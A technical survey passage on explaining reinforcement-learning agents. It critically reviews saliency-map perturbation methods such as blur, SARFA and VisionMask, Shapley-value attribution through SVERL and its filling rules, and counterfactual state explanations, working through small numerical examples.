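There is usually no correct saliency map to compare a result with, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose main source of information they knew. They encoded a strong expert agent's most probable action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames. Control agents learned the same task with random hint pixels, so they had to use the rest of the screen. After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

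This is good evidence that the method can find an input an agent relies on, but weaker evidence that every bright region matters. Hint pixels are also easy to find because they are small, sharp and separate from everything else.

The researchers also surveyed 31 students, who watched videos of one overfit and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After seeing the maps, the number who judged the overfit agent more robust fell from 15 to 8, while the number who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 21 students named the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may explain some of the change. But many students said they had switched because the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots", which suggests that the maps influenced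 their judgement.

The maps changed the researchers' explanation of how their Pong agent won. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the maps were bright on the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. After the winning shot, only the ball was bright. The researchers concluded that the agent attended mainly to its own paddle, exploited the predictable game with a precise series of moves, and had overfitted to this opponent.

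The maps support a narrower claim than this, because the blur changes only the current frame and leaves the agent's memory intact. If the memory already contains the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball once may hardly change the logits, even though the agent depends on having seen it. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters and ran a preliminary test on it. A separate test, changing how the opponent plays, can show whether the agent has overfitted to its opponent.

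The maps also helped with debugging. The agents played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps showed that several were tracking corridors but not ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that an agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so there was no direct penalty for being caught.

### Focusing on the chosen action

The blur score combines changes in all the logits, including changes that make no difference to the policy. Suppose two actions have logits of 2.0 and 1.0, which correspond to probabilities of about 73 and 27 per cent. If blurring one patch changes the logits to 2.6 and 1.6, the score is ½(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.36, but the probabilities stay the same. If blurring another patch changes them to 1.4 and 1.6, the score is again 0.36, but the probability of the first action falls to about 45 per cent and the agent prefers the second.

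Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score only the chosen action, and they remove whole objects instead of blurring patches. Their program finds objects by template matching, which slides a small reference picture across the frame and looks for a match. It then paints over each object in the background colour and computes

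object saliency = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

The score is positive if removing the object lowers the expected return and negative if removing it raises the return, as one would expect for a dangerous ghost. Scoring k objects requires only k + 1 forward passes, not the 2k that Iyer and colleagues give, because the unaltered frame is the same every time.

Object saliency, like any score based on a single Q-value, can still give a nonzero score to an object that doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. If removing a ghost raises the Q-value for left from 5 to 8 and for right from 4 to 7, the ghost scores −3, even though the agent goes left in both cases.

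Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 people using clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Participants correctly judged whether a set of maps belonged to a clip 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants given maps predicted the agent's next move correctly 58.0 per cent of the time, and those given ordinary screenshots did so 56.5 per cent of the time, which is not a significant difference. Results varied widely between situations. In one clip, 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the dots. In another, the screenshot group did better.

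Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to isolate what matters for the chosen action. It has two parts. Specificity measures how much the action's advantage over the alternatives depends on the feature. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares with a softmax and takes the fall in the share of the chosen action â:

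Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Relevance lowers the score of features that rearrange the other actions among themselves. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the rest before and after the change, and compares the two sets of shares using KL:

K = 1 / (1 + KL)

If the other actions keep the same relative shares, K is 1, and the more those shares change, the closer K gets to 0. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either is low:

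S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three chess moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and we want to explain the first. The table compares the scores for three pieces.

| Q-values after removing the piece | Half squared change, all moves | Change in chosen move's Q | Δp | K | SARFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

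The piece in the top row matters equally to every move, like a queen that plays no part in the tactic, and only SARFA gives it a score of zero. The piece in the middle row supports the chosen move in particular, and SARFA ranks it highest. Removing the piece in the bottom row makes a different move attractive.

It is less clear that SARFA should lower the score of the piece in the bottom row. In a similar case, Puri and colleagues call a black pawn irrelevant because removing it improves another move without affecting the one played. But in the table, removing the piece changes the agent's choice from the first move to the third, so someone who wants to know why the agent didn't play the third move needs to know about the piece. SARFA's relevance term gives more weight to features that make the chosen move good than to features that make the alternatives bad.

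The softmax also makes SARFA sensitive to the scale of the rewards. In Seaquest, the best two Q-values differed by about 0.04 on average. Q-values of 15.04 and 15.00 would give the better action a probability of only 51 per cent. If removing a feature swapped the two values, the decision would reverse, but Δp would be only 0.02 and the score about 0.04.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with saliency maps and some without. The players solved 56.7 per cent of puzzles without a map and 72.4 per cent with SARFA's maps. They did worse with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues (40.8 per cent) and of Iyer and colleagues (24.6 per cent) than with no map. The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, which contradicts these percentages. In another test, three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's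 maps matched their choices better than the older methods' maps did.

These tests show that SARFA can direct people to the important pieces in a puzzle, but not that its maps match the computation behind the move, because an engine could find the right move differently from a person. SARFA also removes one piece at a time, so it can miss a piece that matters only in combination with others, and it gives empty squares no score even when the move depends on them being empty.

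### Testing five methods on four games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) measured fidelity without relying on human judgement. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and compared five methods: SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, and three methods from image classification.

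Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of solid colour across the frame and records the fall in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers the frame with many random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. For example, if the outputs are 6 and 4 when one pixel is visible, and 4 and 2 when another is, the pixels score 5 and 3. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, blanks out random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the outputs, using the linear model's weights as the patches' scores.

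Huber and colleagues first applied the parameter-randomisation check to 1,000 states from each game. Most of the maps changed, as they should, when the researchers scrambled the network's weights. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was scrambled. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem.

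A likely reason is that a sum of squares over all actions mostly reflects how much the last hidden layer has changed. If the output weights are random and independent with equal variance, the expected score is exactly proportional to the squared change in that layer, so a new set of random weights tends to give a similar map. The version that Beylier and colleagues use scores the hidden layer's activity directly and does not use the output layer. LIME also scored badly on one of the three similarity measures, but Huber and colleagues attribute this to the borders of its patches, which stay in the same place whatever the weights are.

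Next they tested the maps by input degradation, which removes or restores pixels in order of saliency and measures the output. They used the insertion version, which starts from a frame of only black or random pixels and restores 84 real pixels at a time, highest-ranked first. If the ranking is right, the output should rise early, so the score is the area under the curve of output against the fraction of pixels restored. Suppose restoring a frame in four equal steps gives outputs of 0, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1 with one map, and 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1 with another. The areas are 0.825 and 0.425, so the first map is better. They left out deletion, which removes the top-ranked pixels first, because it is too similar to how these methods produce their maps.

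They tested maps of the state's value by tracking the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its Q-value on the real frame. They tested maps of the choice by tracking the action's advantage, defined here as its Q-value minus the average over all actions. The table shows the best method for each combination, with its average score. It includes extra runs of Occlusion Sensitivity with grey patches and SARFA with blur.

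| Game | Q-value, from black | Advantage, from black | Q-value, from random | Advantage, from random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion, black (3.08) | SARFA, black (1.70) | Occlusion, grey (2.98) | SARFA, blur (1.12) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion, black (5.65) | SARFA, black (1.22) | Occlusion, grey (3.54) | SARFA, blur (0.73) |
| Space Invaders | LIME (1.11) | SARFA, black (0.59) | Occlusion, grey (0.07) | Occlusion, grey (1.04) |
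| Breakout | LIME (7.48) | LIME (0.71) | LIME (−0.48) | RISE (0.85) |

One of the two factors Huber and colleagues give for choosing a method is whether the aim is to explain the choice of action or the estimate of the state's value. SARFA was usually best for the action, while Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE were better suited to the value. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the score display is informative about the value of a state, but a player does not need it to choose a direction. The other methods' maps often highlighted the display, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at did.

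The other factor is the type of perturbation. Black patches did well when the test started from a black frame and poorly when it started from random pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, when the test started from random pixels, both Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA with black patches scored below a randomly generated map. Blur was meant to avoid this dependence on colour, but it did better from random pixels than from black. RISE varied least across the tests but scored well below the best method in most of them. The original blur method was not the best in any column.

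The rankings are only approximate because scores varied widely between frames. For Occlusion Sensitivity in Ms. Pac-Man, the average score was 3.08, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The researchers also used the insertion score to choose each method's settings, after trying 4,918 combinations on ten states. This helped each method do well on the test, so the results do not show how well the methods work with default settings.

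### Training a network to draw the mask

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a second network, VisionMask, to decide which pixels to keep. For each frame it produces one mask per action, with a value m between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The mask divides the frame s into two pictures:

kept picture = s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

removed picture = s ⊙ (1 − m) + r ⊙ m

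The reference r fills in the missing pixels, by default with the game's background. Zuo and colleagues keep the agent's weights fixed and pass gradients back through the agent to train the mask network. VisionMask combines the two families of methods by using gradients to search for an effective intervention.

Training rewards a mask if the agent picks the chosen action when shown the kept picture for that action. If the three actions have logits of 3, 1 and 0 on that picture, the chosen action's probability is 0.84 and the loss is −ln 0.84, or 0.17. The contrastive part of the loss compares the chosen action's logit across the masks for different actions. If that logit is 3 with the chosen action's own mask, 2.5 with the second action's mask and 0 with the third action's mask, the chosen action's mask gets a softmax share of 0.60 and the contrastive loss is 0.50. Reducing this loss pushes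 the second action's mask to leave out the evidence for the chosen action.

Another term keeps the masks small, and a further one pushes the agent towards equal probabilities for all actions on the removed picture. This last term assumes that an agent without useful information has no preference among actions. That may be wrong for a racing agent that accelerates by default. If so, training could favour a removed picture that confuses the agent over one that merely lacks the relevant objects.

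VisionMask did very well in the researchers' tests on six games and simulators. In Super Mario Bros., the agent chose the same action from the parts of the frame kept by the mask as from the full frame 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.9 per cent for both the blur method and SARFA. However, VisionMask is trained on almost exactly this task, whereas the older methods rank pixels and were not designed to produce masks. If one of their maps gives a car a score of 0.3, the car appears only faintly in the masked frame.

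The insertion and deletion tests are fairer, although they also use altered frames. VisionMask had the best insertion score in all six environments and the best deletion score in five, often by small margins. For example, its insertion score on the highway simulator was 25.8, compared with 25.6 for SARFA.

Zuo and colleagues also asked 63 people whether VisionMask's maps helped them understand the agents, and over 89 per cent said they did. The researchers did not compare the maps with those from other methods or ask participants to predict an action, so the study measures how convincing the maps are more than how accurate they are. In a few examples, they tested accuracy more directly by removing a highlighted object. When they removed a carnivorous plant from a Mario frame, the agent switched from moving left to jumping right.

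### When the network reacts to the blur or mask

All these methods can give the network unrealistic inputs. A large change in the output may then be caused by the alteration itself and reveal little about how the agent uses the original pixels during play.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ belong to the same paddle and always have equal brightness, and a network computes the logit

z = x₁ + 5|x₁ − x₂|

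In every frame the game can draw, the second term is zero. With both pixels at 1, the logit is 1. Masking only x₂ raises it to 6, and masking only x₁ raises it to 5. Removing the whole paddle sets both pixels to 0 and lowers the logit to 0. Masking single pixels would therefore suggest that the paddle strongly suppresses this action, when it slightly raises the logit. Each measurement is a correct direct effect on the network's output, but the large effects come from the second term, which is always zero in play.

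Image classifiers show the same problem. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that painting the sky a uniform colour in a photograph of a camel may change the prediction drastically, even if the sky was unimportant. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) replaces part of an image's background with random values drawn from a normal distribution. The classifier's score fell because the image had become unlike the training data, and the resulting map could not separate important regions from unimportant ones.

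Huber and colleagues found a related problem in game-playing agents, which sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely perturbed frame than to the real one. If the value is 8 on a black frame and 5 on the real frame, restoring the picture lowers the output overall, and an early rise no longer indicates a good map. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 makes the problem worse, because it divides by 5 − 8 = −3 and turns the curve upside down.

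A trained mask can make the problem worse, because training searches for whatever changes the output. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), warn that a learned mask can exploit quirks of a network and so fail to represent any natural change. They shift the mask randomly by a few pixels during training so that it cannot depend on an exact pattern. VisionMask's results also depend on what fills the masked area. In Super Mario Bros., its insertion score was 67.5 with the game's background and 51.7 with black, but black gave the better deletion score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cautions that such tests depend on the size of the altered regions and on what replaces them, and that filling with a fixed value can confound the results.

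One remedy is to make only changes that the game could produce. Painting over a dot in Ms. Pac-Man gives a frame much like the one that appears after the player eats the dot, whereas painting over Ms. Pac-Man herself gives a frame that never occurs in normal play. For the same reason, Puri and colleagues do not remove kings from the chessboard.

Another option is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, an approach that *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) traces to Chang and colleagues. But a good model may put back what the experimenter removed. If someone erases the ball from one of four stacked Pong frames, the model could infer its position from the other three and redraw it. The output would then hardly change, even if the network relies on those pixels. The score therefore measures the information the patch adds to the rest of the input, which can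 be zero even when the patch has a large direct effect on the output.

Researchers sometimes want to measure how a policy reacts to a strange input. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) studies robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. It changes the texture or geometry of regions that should not matter for the task, or adds patches to them, and compares the change in the action with the change in the saliency map. The correlations between these changes were 0.64 to 0.78 for the saliency method it proposes. A policy that reacts to an irrelevant patch has a real weakness, and here a good map should reveal the reaction even though the patch was not in the original scene.

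## Removing sets of features: Shapley values

Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors and its policy brakes if either of them reads 1. An obstacle appears and both read 1. Setting one sensor to 0 changes nothing, because the other still triggers the brakes, so a method that changes one input at a time gives both sensors a score of zero. Now suppose the policy brakes only if both sensors read 1. Setting either sensor to 0 then stops the braking, so each sensor gets full credit, and the scores add up to twice the actual change.

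Blurring one patch or deleting one object at a time can mislead in both ways. RISE and LIME partly avoid this by hiding random combinations of pixels. Shapley values go further by averaging a feature's effect over every combination of the other features.

### Dividing credit among players

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the payoff of a joint effort fairly among the players who produced it. Let v(C) be the payoff that a set of players C achieves without the others, and let n be the number of players. The Shapley value of player i is

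φᵢ = Σ over sets C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The second bracket is what player i adds by joining C. If the players join one by one in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C join before i. The Shapley value is therefore player i's average contribution over all possible orders.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass it, so if all three are in favour, removing any one of them makes no difference. For party C, the calculation is:

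| Parties already in favour | Weight | What C adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 0 |
| A | 1/6 | 1 |
| B | 1/6 | 1 |
| A and B | 1/3 | 0 |

The total is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The other two parties also get 1/3, because whichever party joins second changes the outcome of the vote, and each party joins second in two of the six orders.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies four axioms. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), players who always contribute equally get equal shares (symmetry), a player who never contributes anything gets zero (nullity), and the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sums of the shares in each (linearity). Nullity doesn't follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the payoff equally among all players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but gives a share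 to players who contribute nothing.

Each of the two sensors has a Shapley value of 1/2, whether the car brakes when either sensor reads 1 or only when both do. The sensor that joins first gets the credit under the first rule, and the one that joins last gets it under the second. The values now add up to the correct total, but they no longer show that changing one sensor has no effect under the first rule and prevents braking under the second.

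### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

In Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the same researchers introduced a framework called SVERL, which they extended in 2025. The players are the features of a state, such as the x and y coordinates of an agent in a grid. The payoff depends on what one wants to explain, and the extended framework has three options:

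- Behaviour is the probability of an action.
- Outcome is the expected return. The 2023 paper calls it performance.
- Prediction is an estimate of the expected return, made by the agent or by an observer.

Each needs a function v(C) that gives the payoff when only the features in C are known. For behaviour, SVERL takes all the states the agent visits in which those features have their current values, and averages the probability of the action over them, weighted by how often the agent visits each state:

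behaviour(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

Here s is the state we want to explain, s_C is the known part of it, and π(S, a) is the policy's probability of action a in state S. For prediction, SVERL averages the value estimate over the same states:

prediction(C) = E[ v̂(S) | S_C = s_C ]

The function outcome(C) is the expected return from state s if the agent chooses its action using the averaged probabilities from the behaviour function whenever it is in s, and follows its normal policy in every other state. A feature therefore gets credit for the return only if hiding it leads to different actions that earn a different return.

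A car that navigates by road signs shows how the three can differ. At the first junction, the sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the car turns right. At the second, the sign reads "left, 2 miles" and the car turns left and arrives. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The features are the direction and the distance, and either one distinguishes the junctions. In each case below, the two features get equal credit.

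| Credit for each feature | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Without the sign, the car would turn right half the time at either junction. At the first junction this would not affect the return, because a left turn leads to the destination by a route of the same length. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and gives a return of −1, so the average return from guessing is 4, and seeing the sign raises it by 5. The value estimate without a sign is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The sign at the first junction lowers this estimate by 0.5, because it shows that the car still has two turns to make.

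### Why a value estimate does not explain performance

Before SVERL, several researchers had applied SHAP, a popular software package for approximating Shapley values, to agents' value functions. Beechey and colleagues argue that the resulting scores do not explain how well an agent performs, and demonstrate this in a small grid. States 1 and 2 are side by side in the bottom row, with states 3 and 4 above them and the goals above those. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching a goal. The best action is always to go north, which gives a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above.

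If the agent is in state 1 and knows neither coordinate, the predicted return from going north is (8 + 8 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 8.5. Learning that y is 1 lowers the prediction to 8. If the agent already knows x, it could be in state 1 or state 3, so the prediction is again 8.5, and learning y again lowers it to 8. The Shapley value of y is therefore −0.5. But an agent that always goes north gets a return of 8 from state 1 whether or not it knows y, so the outcome credit of y is zero.

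The Shapley values for a value estimate can also be zero for features that affect the outcome. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is zero in every state. The Shapley values of all nine squares for this estimate are therefore zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose.

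Behaviour scores can't replace outcome scores either, because an action's probability doesn't measure how much worse the alternatives are. In another grid, Beechey and colleagues found a state in which x contributed more than y to the probability of the best action, but knowing x also made the worst action more likely, and the two features contributed equally to the return.

A feature can reduce the return. The extended paper describes a grid in which the agent should go east from state 1 and north from everywhere else. State 2 has the same y coordinate as state 1, and the agent visits state 2 twice as often. In state 2, an agent given only y hits a wall by going east a third of the time, and its average return is 6.5. With neither coordinate, the average is 6.83 because going north is usually right. With x alone or both coordinates, it is 7. The credit for y is half of [(6.5 − 6.83) + (7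 − 7)], or about −0.17, and the credit for x is about 0.33.

These scores describe single states, and averaging them may not give a useful summary. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour and prediction scores average to zero over the states the agent visits, because they measure departures from an average over those states. The 2023 paper instead measures how much return the agent loses when a feature is hidden in every state. In a grid like the one with the wall, x scores 1.43 on this measure and y scores 0.64.

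### Two ways to fill in missing features

A policy network needs a complete input, so an experimenter who hides a feature must replace it with something. One could instead train a new policy for each set of features, but Beechey and colleagues point out that training might not converge and the new policy might not resemble the original. One could also use a special value that means "unknown", but the network was never trained to interpret it.

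Both remaining options draw the missing features from states the agent visits. Conditional filling, which SVERL uses, draws only from states that match the known features. Independent filling draws from all visited states, whether or not they match:

conditional: E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

independent: E[ π(s_C, S_rest, a) ]

Suppose two binary features are always equal, and both are 1 half the time. The policy depends only on the first feature, and the agent goes if that feature is 1. Both features are now 1, and we want to explain why the agent goes.

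| Known features | Probability of going, conditional | Probability of going, independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ when only the second feature is known. Conditional filling then sets the first feature to 1, so the agent goes, while independent filling still sets it to 0 half the time. Each feature therefore gets ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 under conditional filling. Under independent filling, the first gets ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 and the second gets zero.

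Conditional filling looks up cases that occur, so it avoids unrealistic inputs, but it can give a nonzero Shapley value to a feature the policy never uses. Independent filling sets values directly in the network's input. It gives an unused feature a Shapley value of zero, but it has to run the policy on unrealistic inputs, in this example the pair 0 and 1.

The road-sign example has the same problem. Beechey and colleagues describe the distance on the signs as "not used by the agent", yet conditional filling gives it half the credit for the turn. They also show that if we assume a car follows the arrow when the arrow is visible and guesses otherwise, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets zero.

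### Reasons for and against conditional filling

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional filling partly because, of all policies that see only the features in C, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities. They also argue that a policy's response to an impossible state cannot be interpreted. For instance, in the two-feature example, a policy that goes only if both features are 1 would behave the same as the original during play, but independent filling would give the features 0.25 each instead of 0.5 and 0. The difference comes entirely from how the policies respond to unequal pairs, which never occur in play.

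The main argument against conditional filling, which the paper attributes to Janzing and colleagues and to Sundararajan and Najmi, is that an unused feature should get no credit. Beechey and colleagues reply that trained networks tend to use every feature to some degree, so unused features are rare. But this does not solve the problem, because conditional filling can also give too much credit to a feature the network barely uses. If the probability of going is 0.99 times the first feature plus 0.01 times the second, conditional filling still gives each feature 0.25, while independent filling gives them 0.495 and 0.005.

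Conditional filling gives the same scores to any two policies that behave identically in the states the agent visits. For example, the watering agent's records fitted both A = 2C − H and A = 5H − 10, where A is the amount of water, C the crop weight and H the humidity. The scores below are for the amount of water in a field with humidity 4 and crop weight 7, where the agent pours 10 units.

| Policy | Conditional: humidity, crop | Independent: humidity, crop |
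| --- | --- | --- |
| A = 2C − H | 1.25, 1.25 | −0.5, 3 |
| A = 5H − 10 | 1.25, 1.25 | 2.5, 0 |

Only independent filling shows that the second policy ignores the crop and that humidity lowers the amount of water under the first. This seems to me a decisive argument for independent filling when someone wants to know how the network uses its inputs, or what the car will do if one of its sensors breaks, because a broken sensor produces the unequal pairs that conditional filling leaves out. Conditional filling instead measures how much each feature helps an observer predict what the agent will do.

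Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, which is right for conditional filling. With independent filling, however, a nonzero behaviour score proves that the feature has a direct effect on the policy's output for at least some inputs. A score of zero does not prove that the feature has no effect, because positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, suppose the logit is x₁ + 5|x₁ − x₂|, where x₁ and x₂ are the two paddle pixels that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. When both are 1, adding x₂ to the known features raises the average logit by 2.5 if x₁ is unknown and lowers it by 2.5 if x₁ is known. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore zero, although changing x₂ alone to 0 raises the logit from 1 to 6.

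A third option is to use known causal links between features, so that a feature which determines another gets the credit for both.

Even with a clear choice of rule, the scores can suggest explanations that only separate tests can check. In Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 grid, the outcome scores of unopened squares that hid mines were negative. A possible explanation is that seeing these squares as unopened makes the agent more likely to open them. Beechey and colleagues tested this by computing each square's contribution to the probability of opening that square, and the contributions were positive.

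### Approximating the values with neural networks

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, and each evaluation averages over the agent's states. Eight features give 256 sets, and 36 give about 69 billion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the values instead of computing them exactly. Their method, FastSVERL, uses conditional filling.

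The first network estimates the payoff for any set of known features. For behaviour, it receives a state with some features masked and is trained to predict the policy's action probability in the full state. Different states can look the same once masked, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their action probabilities, which is the conditional average that SVERL requires. In the two-feature example, with both features masked, the action probability is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the network learns to output 0.5.

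The second network outputs a credit for every feature at once. Training picks random sets of features and pushes the sum of each set's credits towards the payoff of that set minus the payoff of the empty set. A final correction adjusts every credit by the same amount so that they add up to the right total. In the two-feature example, knowing either feature raises the probability by 0.5, so the network learns a credit of 0.5 for each. These add up to 1 instead of 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving the exact values of 0.25. Once trained, the network explains a new state in one forward pass.

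Outcome explanations need another network to estimate the return for every combination of state and set of hidden features. This network can learn from new episodes or from the agent's stored experience. Training was faster with stored experience in the experiments, but this approach works only if that experience covers the relevant states.

Beechey and Şimşek compared the estimates with exact values in a small grid and in versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the smallest version, with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all the networks needed to explain outcomes. This bound is loose, because a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, and many credits are no larger than that. Errors in the first network also carried over to the credits. The largest version in which they could compute exact values had 15 features and more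 than 100,000 states, and there they could do so only for behaviour and prediction.

To measure how the amount of training needed grows, the researchers used grids with different numbers of dimensions and counted the updates needed to reach an error of 0.01. The number of updates rose roughly as a power of the number of states, but hardly changed with the number of features when the number of states was fixed. In three much larger Mastermind games, with 24 to 36 features and up to at least 280 billion states, the first network for behaviour needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million. The researchers ran all experiments on a single workstation with one graphics card, but did not record how long they took.

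In these large games they could check that training converged, but not that the credits were right. The second network's loss measures how well it fits the first network's estimates, so it can be low even when the credits are wrong. The final loss for outcomes rose from 0.16 in the smallest of the three games to 0.76 in the largest. The longer games have a wider range of possible returns, which probably explains part of the increase.

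A variant of the method drops the first network. To estimate a set's payoff during training, it picks one random stored state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability there. Single samples are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behaviour explanations, and the credits were as accurate as those trained on exact payoffs. It saved little time for outcome explanations, where most of the computation goes into estimating the return.

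The variant relies on finding stored states that match, which is difficult when features are continuous. If no two stored states have the same speed, knowing the speed is enough to identify the state. If this is true of every feature, they all get the same credit, whatever the policy does. Beechey and Şimşek say continuous states are a challenge because stored experience covers them too sparsely, and suggest learning a model of which states the agent visits. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help people understand an agent.

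## Finding a nearby state in which the agent would act differently

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 50 metres away and doesn't brake. We can explain this by describing a similar state in which it would have braked, such as one where it is travelling at 26 metres per second. A state that is close to the actual one, but in which the agent would have chosen a different action, is called a counterfactual state. Saliency maps and Shapley values score parts of the actual state, while a counterfactual state is a complete second state that people can compare with the actual one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts only five methods that explain agents with counterfactual states.

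### What counts as nearby

Finding a counterfactual state is an optimisation problem:

minimise d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = a′ and s′ being realistic

Here s is the actual state, s′ the altered one, d a measure of distance, π(s′) the action the policy chooses in s′, and a′ the action we are asking about. If any action other than π(s) is acceptable, the first condition becomes π(s′) ≠ π(s). *STACHE* (2025) uses this version and also reports a robustness region, the set of states around s in which the action stays the same, to show how stable the decision is.

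Suppose the car brakes when 2v − D is above zero, where v is its speed and D its distance from the obstacle. At a speed of 20 metres per second and a distance of 50 metres, 2v − D is −10, so the car doesn't brake. The gradient of 2v − D is 2 for speed and −1 for distance, whether the obstacle is 50 or 500 metres away. It therefore shows which input the policy is more sensitive to, but not how close the car is to braking. The table lists three changes that bring the car to the point of braking.

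| Change | Speed | Distance | Straight-line size of change | Sum of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed only | 25 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance only | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 24 | 48 | 4.5 | 6 |

The smallest change alters both inputs if we measure it in a straight line, but only the speed if we add up the sizes of the changes. If we record the distance in tens of metres, changing only the distance becomes the smallest of the three changes. All three explanations are true, and how we measure the change determines which one people see.

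*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) places counterfactual explanations on the top level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. This label adds little for the policy network alone, because there are no hidden background variables to infer. The definition quoted in the paper also holds all other variables constant, so it describes a direct effect.

### Drawing altered Atari frames

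For an agent that plays from images, the hard part is keeping the altered state realistic. A search over raw pixels can change the agent's action through edits too small to see, which explain nothing to a person. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore search in a compressed space and train a network to turn the result into an image.

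The method splits a trained agent's network in two. The lower part turns four stacked frames into 256 numbers, called z, and the last layer turns z into action probabilities. Two further systems learn from frames of the agent's play.

In the first system, an encoder compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and a generator redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The generator could ignore the probabilities if the 16 numbers contained everything it needed. To prevent this, a third network is trained to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction as hard as possible. The generator then has to use the probabilities to draw whatever in the frame is related to the action.

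The second system, an autoencoder, compresses z into 128 numbers, w, and expands them again. It is trained so that nearby points in the compressed space correspond to realistic activity in the agent's network.

To explain a frame, the method starts from its compressed point w₀ and looks for a point w that minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + ln(1 − p(a′ | w))

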